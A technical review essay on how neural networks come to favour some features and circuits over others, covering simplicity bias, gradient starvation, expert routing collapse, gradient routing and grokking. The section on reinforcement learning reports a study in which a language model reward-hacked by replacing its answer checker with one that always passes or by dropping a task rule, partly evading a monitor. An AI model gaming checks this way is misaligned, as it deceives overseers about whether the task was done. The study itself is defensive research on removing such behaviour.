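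The experiments used data with two features that varied in how predictive and how available they were. When the features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was 64 times larger than the core feature, networks relied on the shortcut too much, even though it was right 85% of the time and the core feature 90%. The bias toward the more available feature was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models had very little of it, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. One reason linear models had so little is that the classes overlapped, which gives a linear classifier a single best solution. Making a feature larger only makes its weight in that solution smaller.

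Hermann and colleagues also proved, for an approximation of very wide two-layer ReLU networks, that the output is always more sensitive to the more available of two equally predictive features. The theorem doesn't show how large this bias is. A standard image network tended to classify by the larger of two coloured shapes, even when the smaller one was more predictive. In a dataset of birds on land or water backgrounds, making the background smaller or removing its colour helped networks recognise birds that were on the "wrong" background.

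Predictivity and availability are harder to separate outside such controlled data. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measure of a shortcut's availability rose with the shortcut's correlation with the label.

None of these preferences passes the equal-usefulness test for self-reinforcement, because a simple or large feature gets a larger gradient from the first step.

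### The effect of the optimiser

Most of this theory assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train large language models with other optimisers, such as Adam. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient. In its simplest form, with no memory of earlier steps, it uses only the gradient's sign. In the one-example model, the late feature's weight would then grow at full speed even at a margin of 5, because a gradient of 0.0067 moves the weight as far as a gradient of 0.5.

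In *The Rich and the Simple* (NeurIPS 2025), Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues showed that Adam is less prone to simplicity bias than gradient descent. They analysed two-layer networks on data where one class formed a single cluster and the other formed two. A straight line separated the classes fairly well, but the best boundary was bent. Under gradient descent, all the hidden units lined up with a single coordinate and the boundary was straight. Under a form of Adam that uses only the sign of the gradient, some units used both coordinates, which produced a bent boundary closer to the best one.

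The proof also shows that simplicity bias doesn't require gradient starvation. It uses a linear loss, whose gradient stays the same size however large the margin gets, so learning one feature can't shrink the residual that trains the others. Gradient descent still learned the simple solution.

In experiments with more usual losses, Vasudeva and colleagues added a coloured patch to pictures of digits and reversed the colours at test time. A network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, got 66.6% right, and one trained with Adam got 86%. They also used the combined images of digits and vehicles, with digits that matched the label 95% of the time. Accuracy on the worst-classified group of images was 0.81% with SGD and 14.17% with Adam, so even with Adam the network still relied mostly on the digit.

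Adam didn't help in Pezeshki and colleagues' two-coordinate example, so it isn't a general solution. Vasudeva and colleagues also note that simple features can be better when new data resemble the training data. An optimiser that strengthens neglected features can also strengthen a bad one, as Muon did with the bright pixel in Dragutinović and colleagues' experiment.

### Is the effect permanent?

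Turner has used gradient starvation to explain why early values might last, which would require the effect to be permanent or close to it. In theory, it isn't permanent in a linear classifier. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved that when a linear boundary can separate the data, the gradient of the logistic loss isn't zero at any finite weights, so learning slows but never stops. The weights grow roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training time, and their relative sizes approach those of the maximum-margin solution, which makes the smallest margin on any example as large as possible for a given total size of the weights. That solution doesn't depend on the starting weights, so a head start has no effect in the limit.

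In the model with one example and two features of equal size, the maximum-margin solution gives the features equal weights, but the network may take an extremely long time to reach it. Soudry and colleagues showed that the loss falls in proportion to 1/time, while the distance from the maximum-margin direction usually falls only in proportion to 1/log(time). Halving that distance therefore requires roughly squaring the number of training steps.

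Both weights in the model now get the same gradient, so the early weight keeps its lead of 5. The late weight is half as large as the early one only once the late weight reaches 5 and the early one reaches 10. This takes about 1.6 million more units of time, over 10,000 times as long as the early weight took to reach 5. If training stopped at any ordinary point, the late feature would still be far behind.

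Nonlinear networks may never learn the other features, even with unlimited training. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines simplicity bias without requiring anyone to name the features in advance. A network has *low-dimensional* simplicity bias if its output depends on only a few directions in the input space, even though another network could classify accurately from the remaining directions. Replacing one input's components along those remaining directions with another's would then leave the output almost unchanged.

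They considered data whose coordinates are independent of one another within each class. One coordinate separates the classes with a straight boundary, and the others need more complicated boundaries. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer in the rich regime, they proved that if training converges, under some technical conditions, the final network uses only the simple coordinate. This network is the maximum-margin solution for its kind. Training longer would therefore not make the network rely on the complex features, because the solution it approaches doesn't use them.

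The theorem doesn't cover deeper networks, but Morwani and colleagues also found low-dimensional bias in networks trained on real images. They then removed the directions that one network used and trained another on what was left. Combining the two networks gave a classifier that was more robust to random noise, so the part of the images that the first network ignored contained useful information.

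All of these limits assume that the leading feature can classify every training example correctly. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied what happens when it can't. In their data, a core feature always gives the right label, and a simpler "spurious" feature agrees with it on a fraction *q* of examples. Once the network has learned to use the spurious feature as well as possible, its residual is 1 − *q* on the examples where that feature is right and *q* where it is wrong. The average residual available to the core feature is

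*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*).

Without the spurious correlation, the core feature's gradient would be 0.5, so the correlation multiplies it by 4*q*(1 − *q*). This factor is 0.96 at *q* = 0.6, 0.36 at *q* = 0.9 and about 0.04 at *q* = 0.99. It reaches zero only at *q* = 1. The two terms in the sum are equal, so at *q* = 0.9 the 10% of examples that the spurious feature gets wrong supply half of the core feature's gradient.

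The formula assumes that one part of the network has learned the spurious feature perfectly and the rest still contributes almost nothing. Qiu and colleagues trained small networks on artificial problems in which each feature was a logical function of several inputs, and the results matched the formula's main implication. At *q* = 0.99, the networks took much longer to learn the core feature, but they eventually learned it perfectly. Separate subnetworks computed the two features. When *q* was high, the spurious subnetwork remained after the network had learned the core feature, but it shrank when *q* was about 0.6. In problems where learning simple parts of a feature helps the network learn harder parts, the network learned both features at the same time.

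This recovery seems to conflict with the result of Shah and colleagues, whose networks kept relying on a feature that was wrong 5% of the time. Memorisation probably explains the difference. Those networks classified between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples correctly, but only about 95% of new ones. The exceptions restored the gradient, but the networks apparently memorised most of them instead of learning a complex feature that would explain them. Qiu and colleagues' main experiments drew fresh examples throughout training, so memorising exceptions couldn't help. When the researchers limited the data, a slower start for the core feature led to worse final performance.

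A network can also learn a feature without using it much. Researchers check for this by retraining only the last layer on data where the spurious feature is no longer informative. When Vasudeva and colleagues did this with the images of digits and vehicles, accuracy on the worst-classified group rose from 0.81% to 71.04% for the SGD network and from 14.17% to 84.66% for the Adam network. The earlier layers had evidently learned a good deal about the vehicles, even though the networks' answers followed the digits. Qiu and colleagues found that this retraining works mainly by reducing the last layer's weights on the spurious subnetwork. Tests that measure only a network's answers, such as the shuffling tests, can therefore make starvation look more complete than it is.

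## Does the circuit that starts ahead win?

A circuit that starts ahead often wins, even against others that could do the task equally well. How completely it wins depends on the network's capacity and on what shrinks the losing circuits. The clearest evidence comes from a small arithmetic task, because researchers can list the competing circuits before training. Developers also intervene in this competition, in one case trying to cancel the early leader's advantage and in another creating that advantage on purpose.

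### Competing circles in modular addition

Modular addition wraps around at some number *p*, as hours wrap around at 12. With *p* = 59, for example, 40 + 30 gives 11. Small networks often solve this task by placing the numbers on a circle, so that adding two numbers becomes adding two angles. A circle of frequency *k* puts the number *t* at the point

(cos(2π*kt*/*p*), sin(2π*kt*/*p*)).

Frequency 1 keeps the numbers in their usual order around the circle, while frequency 2 places each number two positions on from the one before. If *p* is prime, every frequency gives each number a different place. Frequencies *k* and *p* − *k* describe the same circle, so there are 29 different circles for *p* = 59. Multiplying every number by *k* turns one circle into another and keeps all the sums true, so the circles are equally good for the task. By design, this task therefore comes closer than most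 to meeting the equal-usefulness test.

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* followed these circles through training. Each number had an embedding, a list of 128 adjustable values, and an MLP computed the answer from two embeddings. A random embedding contains a little of every circle. The experimenters measured how much of each with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into its frequencies, and called this amount the frequency's signal. All 29 signals were roughly similar at first. By the end of training, 3 to 5 circles remained and the other signals had fallen almost to zero.

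To test whether the initial signal mattered, the experimenters took 10 random embeddings and trained a network from each one 50 times, varying the MLP's starting weights and the data. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and how often it survived was 0.85. When they raised a frequency's signal far above the average, it survived almost every time, and when they lowered the signal far below the average, it rarely did. In embeddings built with only two sizeable frequencies, the larger one always survived. This is good evidence that the strength of the initial signal itself matters, because the experimenters set it and the frequencies were otherwise interchangeable.

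The speed of early change also helped predict survival. Weight decay made all the signals shrink in the first few steps, but those that shrank less were more likely to survive. A straight boundary based on initial signal and early change separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. But if only 3 to 5 of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that every frequency will die is right 83% to 90% of the time, so the boundary is at best slightly more accurate than that.

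No single circle took over, partly because the network needed several to do the task accurately. When the experimenters kept only one circle in a trained network, the network could no longer do the task. With two circles the error was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. Even when they removed all but the strongest frequency before training in another run, some of the missing ones returned and the network finished with four circles.

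More circles also survived in wider embeddings. Without weight decay, all of them survived, but the network failed on new sums. The gradient reaching the embedding was close to zero after about 1,000 steps, and from then on weight decay was the main influence on the signals. This suggests that the gradient first stopped maintaining the losing circles, and weight decay then removed what was left of them.

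### The race inside a single neuron

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how one frequency outgrows the others within each neuron. Its main example has *p* = 23, which allows 11 frequencies, and a network with 512 hidden neurons. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies and ends training with almost only one.

A frequency appears in a neuron as two waves, one in its input weights and one in its output weights. Let *a* and *b* be the heights of these waves. The waves work together best when the phase of the output wave (its position along the cycle) is twice that of the input wave. Let *D* be the mismatch, which is zero when the phases fit. For neurons that square their input, and while all the weights are still small,

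growth of *a* = 2*p* × *ab* × cos *D*,

growth of *b* = *p* × *a*² × cos *D*,

growth of *D* = −*p* × (4*b* + *a*²/*b*) × sin *D*.

Better alignment makes a frequency grow faster, and greater height makes it align faster. At this stage, each frequency grows at its own pace, unaffected by the others, because the network's answers are still close to uniform guesses and the error is about the same for every frequency.

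Suppose that all the waves start at the same height *κ*, and call the eventual winner 1 and the runner-up 2. The logarithm of the ratio between their output waves then grows at the rate

*p*(*b*₁ − *b*₂)(2 + *κ*²/(*b*₁*b*₂)) cos *D*₁ + *p*(2*b*₂ − *κ*²/*b*₂)(cos *D*₁ − cos *D*₂).

The first term comes from the difference in height and the second from the difference in alignment. At the start the heights are equal, so the first term is zero and only alignment can separate the two frequencies. With mismatches of 0.2 and 0.6 radians, the log-ratio grows at about 0.15*pκ*. If both frequencies are later fully aligned, with heights of 3*κ* and 2*κ*, the second term is zero and the first is about 2.2*pκ*. The log-ratio then grows about 14 times faster than at the start, entirely because of the difference in height.

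He and colleagues prove that when all frequencies start at the same height, the one with the smallest initial mismatch wins with high probability. That frequency does not pass the equal-usefulness test at first, because making a wave taller reduces the loss less when the wave is badly aligned. Once the winner and a rival are both aligned, they are equally useful, and any further gain in the winner's share is self-reinforcement. In simulations that varied height and mismatch separately, waves that started taller were also taller later, for a given mismatch.

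The increase in share fits the rule from the chains of weights. Squaring the input makes a neuron's contribution proportional to *a*²*b*, a product of three factors. The contribution of an aligned frequency therefore grows at a rate proportional to its own size to the power 4/3, as it did with three weights per chain. This growth can also make a few neurons dominate the network. He and colleagues report that training with squared inputs was often unstable because the best-aligned neurons grew so fast that the others didn't grow enough. ReLU neurons, which multiply only two factors, ended up with nearly equal strengths, although the AdamW optimiser may also have evened out their growth.

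A frequency that loses in one neuron can still win in another, so an early leader can shut out its rivals within a neuron without shutting them out of the network. All 11 frequencies were present across the 512 neurons at the end of training. In 128-neuron networks that He and colleagues built by hand, using all 11 frequencies instead of one reduced the loss from 1.64 to practically zero. The 29 circles in the earlier experiment had to share one embedding under strong weight decay, which probably explains why most of them vanished.

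### What remains of the lottery ticket idea

These results revive part of the lottery ticket hypothesis. Researchers find a "winning ticket", a subnetwork that does as well alone as the full network, by training the whole network, pruning it, and retraining what is left from its original starting weights. The hypothesis explains why a subnetwork can succeed, but it doesn't cover whether the subnetwork will outgrow others inside the full network, or whether its initial strength is the reason.

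*Survival of the Fittest Representation* describes later proposals that good subnetworks could be found without any training, as well as work that transferred winning tickets to new setups. The work on modular addition keeps the idea that the starting weights favour some candidates. Here the candidates are circles defined mathematically in advance, so researchers can measure the winners' initial properties without first using training and pruning to identify the candidates.

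One of its experiments closely resembles the original test. After training a network, the experimenters went back to its starting embedding, kept only the two frequencies that had ended up strongest, and trained it again. The network reached a very low error sooner than the full version did. With two randomly chosen frequencies, it trained poorly and had at least three circles by the end. The chosen pair may have done better because its initial signals were larger, but the experimenters did not equalise the signals, so this test cannot separate the effect of signal strength from that of other advantages.

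### How favoured experts get more data

Many large language models use a mixture of experts, in which a layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). *RouterInterp* (2026) describes the usual design. The router gives expert *i* a score *h*ᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

*g*ᵢ = exp(*h*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*h*ⱼ).

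The experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities. The other experts do not affect the output, so they get no gradient from that token.

An expert that the router happens to score higher gets more tokens, learns more from them and produces better outputs. Because its outputs are better, training raises the router's score for that expert, which brings it still more tokens. According to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), routers without a balancing mechanism usually send tokens, and therefore gradient, to only a small subset of the experts. Engineers call this routing collapse.

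*A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) asks whether feedback alone could cause such a collapse. It reduces the problem to one equation for two experts. A simple equation of this type illustrates the idea. Let *h* be the difference between the two scores, so that the difference between the experts' shares of the tokens is tanh(*h*/2). If use raises an expert's score while the scores otherwise drift back toward equality, then

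growth of *h* = *c* × tanh(*h*/2) − *h*,

where *c* is the strength of the feedback. When *c* is below 2, any lead fades away. When *c* is above 2, even a tiny lead grows, and at *c* = 3 it grows until one expert gets about 93% of the tokens. A constant push toward the other expert must then exceed about 0.42 to dislodge the leader, although the slightest push would have decided the outcome at the start. The lead is therefore entrenched. Real routers have many more moving parts, and the 2026 model offers this only as a possible mechanism.

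The experts have the same design, so at the start they differ only in their random weights. One may by chance suit certain tokens slightly better, but the large differences come later, from unequal training. After a while the favoured expert is more useful, and routing tokens to it makes sense. Anyone who measured usefulness only at that point would conclude that the router had selected the better expert, and would miss the feedback that made it better. This self-reinforcement also differs from the kind that comes from multiplying weights, because the early leader gains by getting more of the data.

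The standard remedy adds a penalty to the loss. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives its common form as

*λ* × *n* × Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*P*ᵢ,

where *n* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ the fraction of selected tokens that go to expert *i*, *P*ᵢ its average probability and *λ* the strength of the penalty. With four experts, the part after *λ* equals 1 if usage is even, and 4 if the router is certain to send every token to the same expert. Lowering the probabilities of busy experts reduces the penalty.

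*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the penalty is meant both to prevent collapse and to spread the work evenly over the hardware. Predicting text may require uneven use of specialised experts, so a penalty strong enough to keep all the hardware equally busy can interfere with learning the model's main task.

A newer method, loss-free balancing, evens out usage without changing the loss. It adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score before the router selects the top experts. After each batch, it lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. This gives neglected experts more data, which breaks the loop where it starts. But experts that are used equally may still learn similar things. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) therefore assigns examples to experts partly by whether their gradients are compatible,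 which improved accuracy in tests on English text classification.

### Giving one region a head start

Gradient routing lets experimenters choose which part of a network gets ahead. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method as a way to confine a capability to a known region so that developers could later delete it. The whole network still helps produce the output, but during backpropagation the method blocks some gradients so that selected examples change only the weights in the chosen region.

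Surprisingly, the region also seemed to take up related learning that nobody had routed there. In a model with 303 million parameters, the experimenters routed the updates for the token "California" to one dimension of its internal activations. After training, that dimension was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". This example is weak evidence by itself, because language models tend to represent related words in similar ways anyway.

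Cloud and colleagues call the effect absorption and explain it in three steps. Routed examples first build useful features in the region. Those features then reduce the network's error on related examples that are not routed. As a result, the rest of the network gets a weaker training signal to learn the same features. The last two steps are a form of gradient starvation. Cloud and colleagues add that the process may also strengthen the features that started it.

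A comparison with another method supports this account. The experimenters trained small models on children's stories, labelled only some of the stories about forests and trees, and then tried to remove what the models had learned from all the stories on that topic. Gradient routing removed more than discarding the labelled stories did, though it also made the model worse at other stories. A method with separate experts for the two kinds of story failed unless every forest story was labelled, because the forest expert did not process unlabelled stories and so could not reduce the error on them.

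In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much learning happened outside the chosen region. They trained models on stories in English and Spanish and routed the labelled Spanish stories to a small set of weights. In one run, they also included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, which could change any weight. After they deleted the Spanish region, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled total. For their largest model, with 64 million parameters, this leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, though it was higher in smaller models.

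Shilov and colleagues also tested directly whether an established region gets larger updates. In a trained model with routing switched off, Spanish text produced larger gradients, relative to the size of the weights, in the Spanish region than elsewhere. This is what we would expect if growth compounds, but they measured it after training, in a model that had learned from perfectly labelled data, so it doesn't show how the difference arose. The other weights also got gradients of similar size from Spanish and English, which the researchers found hard to reconcile with how little Spanish those weights had learned. They suggest that the direction of the gradients may matter as well as their size.

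The experimenters chose which weights would form the Spanish region, so those weights were not especially suited to Spanish beforehand. But the region had more than a head start, because the method kept training it on labelled Spanish text throughout. The method also switched the region off on labelled English text, so the other weights learned to process English without it. A cleaner test of self-reinforcement would route examples only at the beginning and then train the whole network normally.

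### Absorption in reinforcement learning

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (October 2026), Ward, Hu and colleagues applied the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. They added two sets of neurons to a language model with 8 billion parameters, one to keep and one to delete after training. When a monitor flagged an attempt as a hack, training on it updated only the disposable neurons. Other attempts updated both sets. They also trained the model on separate coding problems, on which it couldn't cheat, with the disposable neurons switched off.

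The main task was to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression with a target value. The model also returned the program that checked its answer, so it could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed or by removing the rule that it must use each number exactly once. The monitor caught only the first hack.

With no intervention, the model learned to replace the check on most attempts. Penalising flagged attempts eliminated that hack, but the model then removed the rule on about 26% of attempts. With gradient routing, it replaced the check on up to 38% of attempts during training. After the experimenters deleted the disposable neurons, it hacked in any way on only 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% before RL. Deletion without routing left a hacking rate of about 22%, so deletion alone was not enough.

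Ward and colleagues give three possible explanations, which correspond to different claims about self-reinforcement:

- *Pre-empted exploration:* once the model earns high reward with the detected hack, an undetected hack has less advantage, so the model has less reason to take it up.
- *Inoculation:* the disposable neurons already make undetected hacks likely, so these hacks cause only small updates to the other neurons. This resembles gradient starvation.
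- *Absorption:* the disposable neurons already contain features related to hacking, so they take a larger share of each update. This is closest to compounding growth, and is narrower than what Cloud and colleagues mean by the term.

The first explanation fits the arithmetic task, where undetected hacks never became common under routing. The penalty experiment shows that the model could have learned one of them if the leading hack had been unavailable. But the leading hack was probably more useful, because replacing the check works without any arithmetic, while a model that removes the rule must still find an expression with the right value. Replacing the check was also slightly more common before RL (2.0% of attempts, compared with 1.6%), so we can't tell from this result whether it won because it started ahead or because it was more useful.

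Hacks with equal rewards are easier to find in the smaller experiments, which used a model with 135 million parameters. In one, the model answered simple questions and earned the same small bonus for each of several unnecessary words, including "actually" and "indeed", though the monitor missed "indeed". Ordinary training made both words frequent, and neither displaced the other, since an answer could contain both and earn both bonuses. In some of these small tasks, undetected hacks remained common throughout training with gradient routing, yet deletion still greatly reduced hacking, which pre-empted exploration can't explain.

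It can't explain the results of a supervised experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model either, because the training examples there were fixed in advance. Only a fifth of the hacking examples had labels. After its disposable neurons were deleted, the model trained with routing never cheated when prompted to on 99 new tasks, while the version trained without routing cheated on about 80% of them. Routing also did better than a method that trained the disposable neurons on labelled hacks and then froze them, which suggests that inoculation by a fixed set of neurons isn't the whole explanation. However, each method had only one training run.

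The evidence for absorption in the narrow sense is weaker. In exploratory tests on small tasks, Ward and colleagues did not find the strong separation in gradient size that Shilov and colleagues had reported. Ordinary attempts update both sets of neurons, so useful skills can also end up in the disposable set, and deleting it then removes those skills along with the hacks. The RL results show that experimenters can influence where a behaviour develops, but not that the region that first acquires it then receives a growing share of the updates.

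## When does an established circuit lose its place?

An established circuit can lose its place when a slower-growing circuit does the same job better or more efficiently and training continues long enough for that circuit to develop. This happens regularly in small networks, sometimes long after the first circuit has fitted all the training data. But the replacement can also stall or reverse, and the first circuit tends to stay if the two are equally good.

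### Grokking

In 2021, Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on arithmetic could reach perfect accuracy on their training examples while failing on new ones, then much later succeed on both. They called this grokking. The usual explanation is that the network first learns a circuit that memorises the examples, then replaces it with one that computes the answer.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, followed the replacement neuron by neuron. Their network had 1,000 hidden neurons and received 40 numbers, each 1 or −1. It had to learn from 1,000 examples to output the product of three of those numbers, with no indication of which three. To find which neurons controlled its answers, the researchers removed those with the smallest input weights until the answers changed. The number of neurons needed fell by orders of magnitude just as accuracy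 on new inputs jumped from chance to perfect. At the end of training, five runs needed 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

Until shortly before the jump, the neurons that eventually dominated had weights about as large, on average, as those of a random group of neurons. The neurons that dominated during memorisation grew slightly and then shrank almost to nothing. In the competition between circles in modular addition, by contrast, the initial signal predicted which circles would survive. But those circles, unlike a memorising circuit and a general one, were equally good for the task.

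Merrill and colleagues trained with a loss that is exactly zero on any example with a margin of at least 1, so after memorisation the data supplied almost no gradient and weight decay became the main influence on the weights. As the weights shrink, some margins fall below 1 again and the gradient returns, which probably lets a small group of neurons take over.

The first phase sometimes involves more than memorisation. Before grokking, a transformer trained on modular addition could already answer some new sums. Its accuracy matched what it would get by memorising *a* + *b* and giving the same answer for *b* + *a*.

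### The efficiency argument

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the general circuit takes over because it needs smaller weights to produce the same output. The total loss in their experiments is the usual loss plus (*α*/2)‖*θ*‖², where ‖*θ*‖ is the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) and *α* sets the strength of weight decay. Once a network gets every training answer right, it can still lower the usual loss by becoming more confident, but this takes larger weights, which increase the weight decay term. A more efficient circuit produces more confident answers with the same weight norm.

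Suppose that circuit *i* has strength *wᵢ* and that it would have norm *Pᵢ* at strength 1. In a network with *κ* layers of ReLU units and no added constants, multiplying every weight by *c* multiplies the output by *c^κ*. The norm of the circuit is therefore *wᵢ*^(1/*κ*) × *Pᵢ*. If all the circuits give the same outputs on the training data, the total loss is

*L*(Σ *wᵢ*) + (*α*/2) × Σ *wᵢ*^(2/*κ*) *Pᵢ*².

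The first part depends only on the circuits' combined strength, so only the second part can favour one over another. Varma and colleagues prove that if *κ* is below 2, the loss is lowest when each circuit's strength is proportional to

*Pᵢ*^(−2*κ*/(2 − *κ*)).

With *κ* = 1.2, for example, a general circuit that needs half the norm of a memorising one ends up eight times as strong. If *κ* is 2 or more, loss is lowest when the most efficient circuit has all the strength.

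They simulated this case with *κ* = 1.2 and gave the memorising circuit a large head start. Each circuit's strength was the product of two numbers. The first started at zero in both circuits, while the second started at 1 in the memorising circuit and 0.005 in the general one. The general circuit hardly grew for about 2,500 steps, then replaced the memorising circuit. When they made the general circuit less efficient than the memorising one, it never grew. When they gave both circuits equal starts, the general circuit was at least as strong as the memorising one throughout, and there was no delay.

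The theorem identifies the lowest loss but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. With more than two layers, the penalty rises less than proportionally with a circuit's strength, so it costs less to strengthen a strong circuit than a weak one. Varma and colleagues call this a "rich get richer" effect. Suppose that the memorising circuit has settled at a strength where the gradient from the data balances weight decay. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the general circuit then grows only if

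*w*_gen / *w*_mem > (*P*_gen / *P*_mem)^(2*κ*/(*κ* − 2)).

Weight decay can remove an established circuit or protect it, depending on how strong the competing circuit already is. Suppose a general circuit needs half the norm of the memorising circuit. To replace it, the general circuit must already be more than 1/64 as strong in a three-layer network, or 1/16 as strong in a four-layer one. Below that threshold, weight decay shrinks the general circuit faster than the data can strengthen it, and the memorising circuit stays in place. A two-layer network has no such threshold, so the general circuit grows from any starting strength above zero.

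### Dataset size and reversal

A memorising circuit needs more norm for every example it stores, while a general circuit can handle new examples without any more norm. Memorising should therefore need less norm than generalising on a very small dataset and more on a large one, with a critical size in between.

Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers that added numbers modulo 113, a task with 12,769 possible sums. They trained some networks on random answers to produce memorising circuits, and others on large datasets with the right answers to produce general ones. To produce outputs of a given size, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but the general networks did not.

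The theory also predicts that the change can go backwards. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned to add perfectly and continued training them on a small subset of the sums. The networks still got every training sum right, but when the subset was below a certain size, their accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero. The researchers call this ungrokking. They had correctly predicted that the threshold would be the same for different strengths of weight decay, because the strength doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient. Other arithmetic tasks gave mostly similar results.

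Ungrokking is the clearest case here of a fully formed circuit losing its place. Nothing in the smaller dataset contradicted the general circuit, which was replaced only because a more efficient one was available. But some networks that had already generalised kept about 70% accuracy on the other sums with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach that level. The networks that started with the general circuit also reached a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so the old circuit seems to have survived in these cases because it led to a better solution that training from scratch had failed to find.

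When the training set is near the critical size, one circuit may not fully displace the other. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, and at least six ended with only middling accuracy on new sums. Another run stayed at about 55% accuracy for 10 million epochs before it rose to 100%.

### Grokking without weight decay

Networks sometimes grok without weight decay, so efficiency under weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may itself favor efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that networks often fail to grok without weight decay because the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

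A classifier normally turns its scores into probabilities by dividing each score's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about one ten-millionth to 1 still gives 1. So once the right answer's score is about 16 higher than the others, their exponentials are too small to change the sum. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and the right answer's score gets no gradient. Networks trained on modular addition without weight decay stopped improving on new addition problems when this rounding began, and higher precision delayed the stop.

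Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential with a function that grows only linearly for positive scores. Networks generalised without weight decay on three tasks, even though their weights grew substantially. The change to a generalising solution therefore does not require the weight norm to shrink, but it does require some gradient to remain.

The experimenters also found that most of the update after memorisation simply made the existing scores larger, usually by enlarging the weights in the direction they already pointed. This lowers the loss without changing any answer. When they removed that part of each update, the networks generalised without the usual delay. Training had been strengthening the memorised solution, which delayed the general one. This is a weaker kind of reinforcement than growth in a circuit's share, because enlarging all the scores by the same factor leaves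 every circuit's share unchanged.

The later circuit has usually begun to form before accuracy jumps. Chou and colleagues found that roughly 5% to 50% of the improvement in their networks' internal representations of test examples came before test accuracy began to rise. They also traced one well-known example of grokking, on handwritten digits, to an unusual training setup that used enlarged starting weights and only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. The network's representations got worse at first in this setup, and the delay in test accuracy disappeared under standard training.

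Long training doesn't guarantee that an established solution will be replaced. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a single run of 1.5 million steps on small arithmetic problems. Accuracy levelled off near 98% on familiar kinds of addition and subtraction but stayed at 0% on a held-out combination. According to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), earlier experiments on modular addition found that the memorising solution persists when weight decay is too weak, and that the general solution can't form when it is too strong.

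Once the general circuit is dominant, it may persist without the weight decay that helped it become so. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) reports that removing weight decay after grokking, in a model trained on nested brackets, reduced accuracy by only 0.009. Training on the data still reinforced the general circuit, though, so this result doesn't show whether it would persist if another circuit performed better.

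### In-context learning that fades

In grokking, a general solution replaces a narrower one, but the opposite can also happen. In-context learning is a model's ability to use examples in its input to do a new task without changing its weights. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that this ability can appear early in training and then disappear.

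Researchers gave transformers eight handwritten characters with labels, followed by another character to label. Some of the eight belonged to the same class as the last one, so the model could copy their label. Each class kept the same label throughout training, so the model could also memorise the labels in its weights. To measure copying, a form of in-context learning, the researchers relabelled the characters 0 or 1 at random, which made memorised labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose and later fell, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier work in the same setting missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked.

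Weight decay had a different effect here than in grokking. A moderate amount seemed to prevent the decline, at least for as long as the experiments ran, and it weakened memorisation instead. Varma and colleagues suggest that both results occur because, with enough data, copying from the context is more efficient than storing thousands of labels. The same penalty on weights would then remove an established memorising circuit in grokking and protect an established general circuit here.

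### Rivals that help each other

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines the inner workings of a smaller transformer with two layers of attention and only two labelled characters in each input. The network's final strategy relied only partly on memorisation. It used memory to pick which of the two labels in the input belonged to the last character, regardless of which character each label was next to. When the experimenters swapped the two labels, in-context learning gave the swapped answer, while the final strategy still gave the original one. The shift was gradual, with both strategies present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

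The early strategy lost its place, but the strategy that replaced it used most of the same second layer, which finds a label and copies it to the output. When the experimenters put the fully trained second layer into earlier versions of the model, taken from any point after the initial learning phase, those versions behaved almost as before. The change happened in the first layer, where attention heads shifted from attending to the previous item to attending to their own position.

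Sharing also helped the early strategy form. A new network struggled to learn from data that only in-context learning could solve, but it learned quickly when the experimenters gave it the second layer from a model that had moved on to the final strategy. That layer might have helped only because it had once supported in-context learning, so they repeated the test with layers from a model whose training data had never allowed in-context learning. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million sequences still helped, but earlier and later ones did not. A circuit can therefore grow because a part that it can use is forming as part of a competing circuit.

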